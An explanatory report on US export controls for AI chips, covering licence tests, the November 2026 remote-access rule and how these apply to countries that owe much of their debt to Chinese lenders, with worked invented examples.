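# US chip export controls and AI hardware in countries that depend on Chinese development finance

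## AI chips, export licences and Chinese development finance

The United States requires companies to obtain a government licence before they ship many advanced artificial-intelligence chips abroad. The main controls date from October 2022. Washington has used them to keep the chips out of China and, increasingly, to influence which other countries can build AI data centres and who may use those centres. In many of these countries, Chinese state banks have financed railways, dams and telephone networks, often on condition that Chinese companies do the work. How much influence Washington gains there from chip licences depends partly on factors such as the country's credit, its electricity supply and whether a Chinese company can deliver a substitute.

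### AI accelerators

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It performs thousands of simple multiplications at once, whereas an ordinary processor works through a few long chains of instructions. The research group Epoch AI tracks chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and from Huawei and Cambricon in China. Because the chips differ in computing power, analysts usually count them in "H100-equivalents", named after a processor Nvidia released in 2022.

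Training a model takes thousands of these chips working together. A common rule of thumb is that training requires six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one chip would take nearly 3,000 years, while 16,000 chips would take about two months. The chips must keep combining their results during training, so they need very fast connections, which favours very large single sites. The largest data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled about every seven months.

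Running a model is a smaller job than training it. At one byte per parameter, the same model fills 400 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one server with eight H100s can store the model and answer questions. More users need more servers, and a country of heavy users can need thousands of chips, but the servers can be in different places and a ministry can start with one. Most governments that borrow heavily from China would probably buy chips to run models that somebody else has trained.

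Nvidia's chips supply most of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimates. This is partly because the chips are fast and partly because programmers have written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since 2007, and a customer who changes supplier has to adapt and retest that software. Nvidia also sells the links that join chips into large systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million in May 2026. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculates. A poor country that wants 4,000 chips is asking for 0.02% of the stock, so limits on world production would rarely prevent the purchase, but a refused licence might.

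### Export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most American exports need no licence, but an AI chip may need one, depending mainly on its computing power, its destination and the home country of the buyer's parent company. BIS can approve an application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as security requirements at the data centre or limits on who may use the chips. It can also leave the application pending, which may amount to a refusal for a buyer with a half-finished building.

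Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a server full of them can travel from a factory in Asia to Nairobi without entering the United States. US law still covers the shipment, chiefly through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can apply to an item made abroad if the item, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. TSMC's production lines use American machines, and chip designers nearly everywhere use American design software. International Business Times Australia's *10 best AI chip makers 2026* (2026) gives TSMC nearly 90% of the market for the most advanced chips, so a rule that binds TSMC covers most of the supply. The rule has force outside the United States because a company that ignores it risks losing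 American machines, software and customers.

### Loans, contracts and investments

China's overseas lending comes mainly from two kinds of state-owned bank. The policy banks, China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), exist to carry out government policy. The state commercial banks, such as ICBC and Bank of China, are ordinary banks whose largest owner is the state. Together they finance most of China's overseas projects, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2025), a Dutch network of China specialists.

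For someone buying equipment, the type of loan matters as much as the lender. AidData's *TUFF methodology 3.0*, the manual that a research lab at William & Mary, a US university, uses to track Chinese lending, describes the main types. China Eximbank's concessional loan, in Chinese currency, typically runs for 20 years at 2% interest and can cover an entire contract with a Chinese supplier. Its preferential buyer's credit, in dollars, normally covers 85% of the contract, and the borrower must fund the rest. With a supplier's credit, the Chinese company selling the goods lends the customer the purchase price, often using money borrowed from a Chinese state bank.

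Huawei, which makes China's best-known AI chips, has financed customers itself. AidData counted 153 Huawei-financed projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth $1.4 billion in total, or about $9 million each. That is enough for a server room but far less than a railway usually costs. AidData leaves these projects out of its main dataset because researchers disagree on whether Huawei counts as part of the Chinese state, so the standard figures for Chinese official lending omit a type of financing that could easily be used to supply AI servers.

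A tied loan requires the borrower to spend the money wholly or partly on contractors and equipment from the lender's country. For example, China Eximbank lent Kenya $2 billion at commercial rates and $1.6 billion at 2% for the first phase of its standard-gauge railway. AidData's *Chasing China* reports that both contracts required Kenya to import the project's inputs, including timber and cables, from a Chinese exporter. If a government borrowed for a data centre on the same terms, the loan contract would largely determine whose servers it used.

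A construction contract does much less to determine which chips are used. A Chinese company does the building, but the money can come from anywhere. AidData notes that Chinese companies win more World Bank contracts through open international bidding than those of any other country. An owner who pays a Chinese builder from its own funds can still ask for Nvidia chips. In an investment, by contrast, the Chinese company owns part or all of the asset. COSCO Shipping, a Chinese state company, bought 51% of the Greek port of Piraeus in 2016 and a further 16% in 2021. Greece took on no debt in the sale, but it gave up control of the port. A Chinese owner of a data centre would choose the chips, and its nationality alone could trigger the American licence requirement.

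### What counts as dependence

A country is treated here as dependent on Chinese development finance if it owes a large share of its public external debt to Chinese lenders, or if Chinese contractors build most of its infrastructure with Chinese credit. There is no agreed threshold for a "large" share. According to ONE Data, the statistics service of an anti-poverty campaign, debt to China averages less than 6% of developing countries' public external debt but exceeds a third in several African countries, including Zambia and Angola. Those two clearly qualify, while a country near the average would have to qualify on the infrastructure criterion.

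The debt share is the most familiar measure, but it leaves out a good deal of borrowing. The World Bank's *International Debt Report 2025* (2025) defines public and publicly guaranteed debt as foreign debt with a term of more than a year that is owed by governments and state enterprises, or owed by private borrowers and guaranteed by a public body. If a government holds 40% of a data-centre company and guarantees none of its loans, a Chinese loan to that company is not counted. Such omissions may be large. By AidData's count, Chinese state lenders committed $1.09 trillion to borrowers outside the public category between 2000 and 2023, and $1.01 trillion to borrowers inside it. That count includes rich countries, however, so the omissions are probably smaller for a typical low-income government.

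Official records also omit some loans that should be in them. Between the 2022 and 2025 editions of its debt statistics, the World Bank added $229.4 billion of previously unrecorded public borrowing contracted over the previous decade. The Bank checks its records loan by loan against those of the G7 and other members of the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments that China has not joined.

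China's importance as a creditor also depends on which lenders it is compared with. The Lowy Institute's *From lead bilateral banker to chief debt collector* reports that 54 of 120 developing countries pay more to China than to the whole Paris Club. Debt Justice's *Debt payments to private lenders three times higher than to China*, which covers 88 lower-income countries from 2020 to 2025, finds that 13% of external debt payments went to Chinese lenders and 39% to other commercial lenders. The two findings are compatible because the Paris Club has become a minor creditor. The Debt Justice comparison is the better guide to how much Chinese lenders matter to a finance ministry, since it includes everybody the ministry has to pay.

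Chinese credit as a share of GDP includes the loans to companies that the debt share omits, if the count of loans is broad enough. *Peer-to-Peer Lending*, from the Boston University Global Development Policy Center, uses a narrower count that covers only loans from the two policy banks to borrowers with some state ownership or official standing. Even a broad count usually totals loan commitments, so it can include money that lenders never paid out or that borrowers repaid long ago. Assigning loans to countries also requires care, because nearly a fifth of China's overseas lending, according to AidData, goes to a borrower registered in a different country from the project.

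China's share of a country's trade measures a different kind of exposure from debt. Chile sends more than a third of its exports to China, but its government owes Chinese lenders very little. A Chilean minister may worry about copper sales when choosing a chip supplier, but no loan contract with a Chinese bank determines the choice. Trade figures also don't show who financed the goods.

### Three American aims

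American officials have several aims for chip controls, and a decision that serves one can damage another. The original aim is to keep computing power from China, especially from its military and its leading AI developers. Success depends on how much computing Chinese users obtain anywhere in the world, so refusing to license exports to Kenya or Laos serves this aim only to the extent that Chinese users would otherwise have smuggled those chips or rented time on them.

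A different aim is to keep Chinese chips out of other countries' data centres. Under its 2025 AI Action Plan, as summarised by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the US government seeks to export a complete American package, from chips and servers to models and applications. Chinese companies sell their own packages. Zhipu AI, for example, markets models together with hardware that a government can keep on its own premises, in countries that CSET says include Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Refusing an export licence works against this aim because it removes the American competitor from the sale.

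The remaining aim is to win concessions. A government gets its chips in return for investment in the United States, security guarantees, or a promise to drop Chinese suppliers. Washington has also offered money for that last promise. Near the end of the first Trump administration, the US International Development Finance Corporation tried to lend Ecuador $2.8 billion to repay Chinese debts early, in exchange for a commitment to exclude Chinese companies from its telecommunications networks, according to AidData. Bargaining with licences requires a believable threat to refuse them, but *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) argues that export controls have shown governments the danger of being cut off and have pushed them to build their own capabilities.

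### The lesser of two quantities

Whether a refusal has any effect on the amount of AI hardware in a country comes down to a comparison. One side is the number of chips that the country can both pay for and power. The other is the number that suppliers may and can ship to it: US chips under licence, US chips diverted from a permitted buyer to one without permission, and Chinese chips. The country ends up with the lesser of the two:

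chips installed = min(chips it can pay for and power, licensed + diverted + Chinese chips on offer)

When the US refuses an export licence, a country can't buy the chips the licence would have covered. The refusal reduces the country's total number of chips only if the diverted and Chinese chips it can still get are fewer than the number it could have paid for and powered.

In an invented example, a country has $200 million to spend, and each H100-equivalent costs $50,000 installed, including its share of the server and the building. Each chip is allotted one kilowatt of power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each, and the rest of the kilowatt is an allowance for cooling and losses. Suppliers would offer 20,000 licensed chips, 500 diverted ones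 and 1,000 Chinese ones. The two columns differ only in how much electricity the grid can spare.

| Invented example, in H100-equivalents | Grid can spare 10 megawatts | Grid can spare 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay for | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Can power | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Can pay for and power | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| On offer with a US licence | 21,500 | 21,500 |
| On offer after a refusal | 1,500 | 1,500 |
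| **Installed with a US licence** | **4,000** | **1,000** |
| **Installed after a refusal** | **1,500** | **1,000** |

With ten megawatts to spare, the refusal leaves the country 2,500 chips short, so its government has a strong reason to offer something in return for a licence. That would change if Chinese suppliers could ship 3,500 chips instead of 1,000, because the country could then fill its data centre without a licence. With one megawatt, the refusal doesn't reduce the country's computing power, but the US loses at least half of the sale to China. At least 500 of the 1,000 chips would have to be Chinese, whereas a licence would have allowed all of them to be American.

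Chinese credit can raise the amount a country is able to pay. The poorest countries, those eligible for the World Bank's cheapest loans, paid an average of 8.2% on new borrowing from private creditors in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Developing Countries’ External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026). A year's interest on $200 million at that rate is $16.4 million, compared with $4 million on a concessional loan from China Eximbank at 2%. But a loan tied to Chinese suppliers can buy only what they can deliver. If the invented country with ten megawatts borrowed a further $200 million that it could spend only on Chinese chips, the loan would pay for 4,000 chips, but Chinese suppliers would ship only 1,000. The country would install 5,000 chips in all if the US granted a licence. If the US refused, the country would still install 1,500, because it could afford every chip on offer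 even without the loan.

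## How US licence rules follow a chip abroad

Suppose a local data-centre company in the invented country with ten megawatts to spare orders 500 servers containing 4,000 H100s. Before shipping them, the exporter must work out whether the order needs a US licence. That depends on how fast the chip is, how far US law applies to goods made in Asia, where the servers are going, who owns the buyer and, since 19 November 2026, which customers will use the computing power. If the order needs a licence, BIS decides whether to grant one.

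The government added several of these tests because buyers had found lawful ways around the earlier ones.

| Date | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | BIS redefines the speed test and extends the licence to three groups of countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends the licence to the whole world, with quotas |
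| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of some older chips to China case by case |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need a licence |
| November 2026 | BIS adds a licence for data centres that serve Chinese customers, adds five countries, and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

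### The speed of the chip

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers count that as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied.

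Nvidia publishes a speed of about 989 trillion operations a second for the H100 on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, and the TPP is almost the same. Where the results differ, the exporter must use the highest. The exporter must also leave out "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a table of numbers and doubles the speeds in Nvidia's advertising. Using the advertised speed would give a TPP of nearly 32,000.

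BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the thresholds. A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (roughly the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a customer could buy many small, fast chips instead of a few large ones. Somewhat slower chips fall into a less tightly controlled class with its own conditions.

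The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold, so the order in the example is for controlled chips. Nvidia's T4, a 2018 chip for running models, has a TPP of 1,040 and is not controlled under either test. A ministry could buy second-hand T4s for a modest translation service without applying for a US licence, although it would need about 15 of them to match the TPP of one H100.

The original test of October 2022 also measured how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, versions of its existing chips with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, and both chips became subject to the licence requirement.

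### Servers made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule brings all 500 servers under US law even if contract manufacturers build them in Asia. In 2022, the rule's AI chip version applied to goods bound for China. BIS extended it in 2023 to the longer list of countries, and then to every destination through the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS kept the worldwide reach when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis of the November rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

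A chip can fall under US law without needing a licence, but the law also covers its later movements. The EAR cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and "in-country transfers", which include a change of user or use within a single country. If the data-centre company later sells 500 of its chips to a firm across the border, or to a ministry in the same country, it has to go through the same tests as the original exporter.

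BIS penalises foreign companies for breaking these rules. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and vehicle software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. That penalty was half the value of the goods. Four months earlier Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-production equipment, had agreed to pay twice the value, the legal maximum, for sending machines to China through its Korean subsidiary. Bosch reported its own violations and has a large American business to protect. A small trading company with a rented office in Asia would have much less to lose, and BIS might struggle to collect anything from it.

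### The destination

The licence requirement of October 2022 was aimed at China. A year later BIS extended it to most members of three EAR lists: Country Group D:1, for countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4, for missile-technology concerns, and D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Many countries are on more than one list, and BIS exempted listed countries that it also counts among its close partners. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that BIS wanted to close loopholes in the controls on China. After the change, a Chinese buyer could no longer avoid the licence requirement by having chips sent to a neighbouring country on the lists and collecting them there.

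The next extension, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered the whole world. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it came out in the last days of the Biden administration and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could obtain chips fairly freely. China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained largely shut out. Every other country got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each.

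Within the middle tier, small buyers could take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without drawing on their country's quota. Companies that passed a security review could exceed the quota. At 63.3 million TPP, the invented order would have been too large for the small-buyer exemption but would have used only 8% of the quota. The quota would have been no obstacle for most poor countries, but the need to apply was still a burden.

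Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and several allied governments had protested. Morrison Foerster says the promised replacement was never fully defined. The text stayed in the printed regulations for another 18 months, and exporters had to guess which parts still applied.

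A draft discussed in 2026 that would have required approval for clusters of about 1,000 chips did not become law in that form. BIS announced no such rule between January and November, and the rule it issued in November abolishes the worldwide licence requirement. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that a "cut-down" version of the AI Diffusion Rule might reach industry as soon as September. That fits the November rule, which has a threshold of similar size but applies it to the computing power that Chinese customers use. BIS did not announce a formal withdrawal of the draft, so officials may have abandoned it or reduced it to the November rule.

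BIS's 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, restores the licence requirement for the three D groups and extends it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Chips already on their way get a conditional 30-day grace period.

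In the five added countries, a company whose ultimate parent is American needs no licence for its own chips if it sends the required reports to BIS. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are due monthly. Microsoft could therefore install 4,000 chips at a site in Malaysia and file the reports, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for a licence decision.

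BIS can also ease the restrictions on a country. In July 2026 it took the United Arab Emirates off the D:4 list and approved the country's government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. A country's position on the lists depends partly on diplomacy, so its government may be able to change it.

### The owner of the buyer

Even if the invented country is on none of the lists, the order may need a licence if the data-centre company belongs to a Chinese group. Under the headquarters test, in force since 17 November 2023, an order needs a licence wherever the buyer operates if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that exporters can't rely on the delivery address, even if it is in Singapore or the Emirates.

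The test depends on the buyer's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company with a 20% stake would probably not trigger it. A Chinese construction company that builds the data centre and then hands it over would not trigger it either, nor would a Chinese bank that only lends the money. If the bank took ownership after a default, later deliveries could trigger the test because the buyer might then have a Chinese parent.

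BIS wrote the headquarters test into one section of the EAR in 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS then announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so for about a year exporters had reason to doubt whether the test still applied, and some asked. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS replied on 31 May 2026 with guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement remained in full force. The guidance also let genuine data centres keep using chips they had already installed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

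Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without licences, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. Eighteen months looks too long, since only a little over 12 months passed between BIS's announcement and its guidance. Any such sales were legal if the licence requirement had lapsed, but if it never lapsed, they were violations and BIS can still pursue the sellers.

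Exporters must also check the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence for goods the EAR would otherwise let them have without one. The restrictions used to apply only to companies BIS had named, so a listed company could trade through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended them to any company at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended that extension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The updated list of related rules in PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) shows the suspension continuing to 10 January 2027. For AI chips, the suspension makes little difference to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, because the headquarters test already covers them. It matters more where the listed owner is from a country outside D:5. On 23 November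 2026, four days after the new rule took effect, BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List.

### The customers who will use the chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent access to one. BIS had issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014. US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in places where the chips could not be sent without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies made use of this, notably in Southeast Asia.

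The November rule largely keeps the old definition of an export and adds a condition on the hardware. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP, in aggregate, to customers who fail the headquarters test. The data centre can be anywhere, because the rule depends on where the customers are headquartered, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as covering data centres in arms-embargoed countries. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter who deliberately avoids asking can still be liable. BIS also expects data centres and exporters to investigate whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

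The condition still applies after the chips are delivered. If the data-centre company in the example starts with local customers and signs a large Chinese customer two years later, it must get a licence for the change, even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies to whoever holds the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale. The holder also cannot rely on the EAR's de minimis rule, which normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts.

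Data centres that already supplied such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions could harm a company that needs to buy new chips every few years more than a fine would.

The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Large Chinese shopping and video companies can therefore keep renting American chips abroad to run these systems, which is one of their main uses for the chips.

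The threshold is 12 million TPP and each H100 counts for 15,824, so a data centre can supply up to 758 H100s without a licence. Those 758 chips are 19% of the invented country's 4,000.

Newer hardware reaches the threshold with far fewer chips. The GB200 NVL72 is an Nvidia rack, about the size of a large wardrobe, that holds 72 Blackwell chips. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity and, as the definition of TPP requires, the bit length that gives the highest result. It assumes that aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' ratings.

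| Hardware | Speed, in trillions of operations a second | Bit length | TPP | Number that makes up 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 758 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 360,000 | 8 | 2.88 million | 4.2 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 1,080,000 | 4 | 4.32 million | 2.8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 2,520,000 | 4 | 10.08 million | 1.2 |

The figure of "about four racks" is correct for the GB200, but the threshold allows only two whole racks of the later GB300. A GB300 rack also has 72 chips and is no faster than a GB200 rack at 8 bits. Nvidia raised its speed on 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for running models, and the counting method uses the highest figure. A customer who trains models on 8-bit numbers would therefore use up the allowance faster with the GB300 and gain no training speed.

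Only computing power supplied to the covered customers counts towards the 12 million TPP threshold, so a much larger data centre may need no licence. An operator must add its sites together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance work across a network as one system. It is less clear whether the operator must also add its Chinese customers together, because BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in another. Five unrelated Chinese companies could rent 3,790 of the invented country's 4,000 chips without a licence if each had its own allowance, but only 758 in total if they shared one. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how computing power is added up towards it as key subjects for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

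A Chinese company with 758 H100s would need almost four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, which would take 16,000 chips about two months. But some capable models need much less computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024, which drew worldwide attention, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so 758 of either chip would have needed about five months. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese company from training a leading model of 2026 in one rented data centre, but it would not have prevented DeepSeek from training V3 there.

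The allowance is generous for running models. It comes to 94 eight-chip servers, each able to hold a copy of the 400-billion-parameter model, and a company can spread these servers over unconnected sites. Training is much harder to split up, so the rule is likely to restrict training more than everyday use, although BIS says it is targeting both.

The rule also covers chips that American companies did not design. TSMC and other chip manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI accelerator unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country where AI chips need a licence. Start-ups in those countries could therefore find it harder to have their own processor designs manufactured.

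### How BIS judges an application

If any of these tests requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Some applications face a presumption of denial, which means officials expect to refuse them unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Officials review others case by case, weighing the facts of each sale without a presumed outcome.

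Until January 2026, applications to send advanced AI chips to China faced a presumption of denial. President Trump announced in December 2025 that some exports could go ahead in return for a 25% fee to the US government, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect. Pillsbury's *Trump Advanced AI Semiconductors Actions* explains that BIS now considers a chip for China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits closely fit the two chips they were meant for. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, while AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Blackwell chips, with a TPP of 36,000 or more, are well over the TPP limit.

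The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, according to its text in the Federal Register. The applicant must show that the sale won't take production capacity away from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from gaining remote access.

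That last condition is probably the most relevant to a data centre in a third country. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes customer screening as a condition of the China licences, and reports that Washington has also attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to chip approvals. The company in the example should expect similar demands if its order needs a licence. It would have to know who its customers are and who owns them, and might also have to let American officials see the records. Such terms could be politically awkward for a state-owned company whose main customer is its own government's police or tax office.

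BIS also reviews applications under the new data-centre control case by case, so a data centre that wants to supply 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company will not necessarily be refused. In principle, BIS could approve H200s for a Chinese company's own site in China but reject the same company's request to rent slower H100s in Malaysia. Officials might have a reason, since they would know more about a buyer who had passed the screening, but the two policies seem inconsistent.

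### Disputes over the November rule

Some of the criticism is legal. BIS told companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that its controls did not cover remote computing, and data-centre operators signed contracts on that basis. Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those assertions hold, an operator could be liable for something it had good reason to think was legal. BIS answers that the rule logically extends the existing headquarters test, because a company that needs a licence to buy the chips should also need one to use them on a large scale. That is a sensible argument for the policy, but it doesn't settle whether providing remote access was legal before the rule.

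BIS's authority over existing data centres is also open to dispute. When an operator signs a Chinese customer, the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, but BIS can treat the new arrangement as a transfer because the EAR's definition includes a change of use. Congress has considered a bill to bring remote access explicitly under export-control law (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The bill is weak evidence for critics who say the existing law doesn't go far enough, because legislators often write down powers that an agency already claims.

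Other objections concern evasion. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and never cross the threshold at any of them. It could also rent through a local company whose real owner is hard to trace, or tell the operator that its chips were running a recommender system. The rule partly addresses the first two methods, because it counts linked sites together and requires operators to look into indirect ownership. The recommender exemption may be the hardest part to police, because the same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may not be able to tell which they are doing.

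A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve. Four racks of GB200s fall below twelve million TPP, but a single rack of Vera Rubin chips nearly reaches it. Supporters of the controls may see this as an advantage, because the computing power available to Chinese renters stays constant while everybody else's grows. But for operators, it could mean that within a few years an ordinary commercial contract with a Chinese bank or carmaker needs a US licence.

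The exemption for American companies in the five added countries can be criticised as unfair, though BIS can reply that it already has legal power over an American parent company and will receive regular reports. The exemption may also work against one of Washington's own aims, because a Malaysian or Brazilian company that has to wait for a licence might well buy from Huawei instead. A measure that helps keep computing power from China could therefore also put more Chinese chips in other countries' data centres. The seriousness of this risk depends on how quickly BIS handles applications, and the rule is too new to have a track record. The exemption does not appear to cover the data-centre control, so Amazon or Microsoft would still need a licence to supply a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP.

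BIS issued the 132-page rule without advance notice or consultation. BIS says the 2018 export-control law permits this, and the public can comment while the rule is in force. More unusually, BIS (2026) stated in its news release that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy, had ordered and written the rule. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule has the same legal force whoever drafted it, but exporters will bring their questions about linked sites and shared allowances to BIS, whose staff may have to interpret wording they did not choose.

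BIS intends to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It is considering restricting their exports to the United States, requiring new licences for chips and lowering their standing in the export-control system. Foreign companies involved could be added to the Entity List or placed under a temporary export ban. BIS announced these measures without defining what counts as tolerating evasion. A government with few inspectors might fail to notice that a data centre was renting chips to a Chinese company, and Washington could treat that failure as deliberate. For a country that sells clothing or coffee to American customers, an import restriction could cost far more than losing a few thousand chips.

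## Which borrowers from China the rules cover

A country's debt to China does not affect whether its companies need a US licence for AI chips. Laos and Djibouti each owe Chinese lenders about half of their public external debt. A Laotian company needs a licence to buy H100s and a Djiboutian company does not, because Laos is on one of the Export Administration Regulations' lists and Djibouti is on none. BIS drew up these lists for other purposes before the AI chip controls existed.

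### Fifteen borrowers

The table lists fourteen developing countries that owe Chinese lenders at least a tenth of their public external debt, well above the average of less than 6%. It also includes Egypt, which owes them roughly a twentieth, for comparison. Other countries would also meet the threshold, including Cameroon, the Republic of Congo and the Maldives, and none of those three needs a licence. Total borrowing would be a poor guide to dependence. AidData finds that the United States has received more Chinese state credit than any other country, over $200 billion, and that ten of the twenty largest recipients are high-income countries.

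The debt shares are rounded estimates for the mid-2020s, and some are less reliable than others. According to AidData, nearly a third of China's overseas lending now comes from bank branches and affiliates outside mainland China. Debt statisticians may not recognise those lenders as Chinese. The Democratic Republic of Congo's largest Chinese deal, which exchanges minerals for roads, runs mainly through a mining joint venture. Mongolia's share depends on whether its central bank's currency swap with China counts as debt. The estimates are still precise enough to distinguish a country that owes China half of its debt from one that owes China a tenth.

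The country groups come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, as it stood in August 2026. The AI chip licence requirement applies only to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Taiwan is only in D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, so its companies can buy the chips without a licence. None of the fifteen countries is in Group A, the close partners that BIS exempts.

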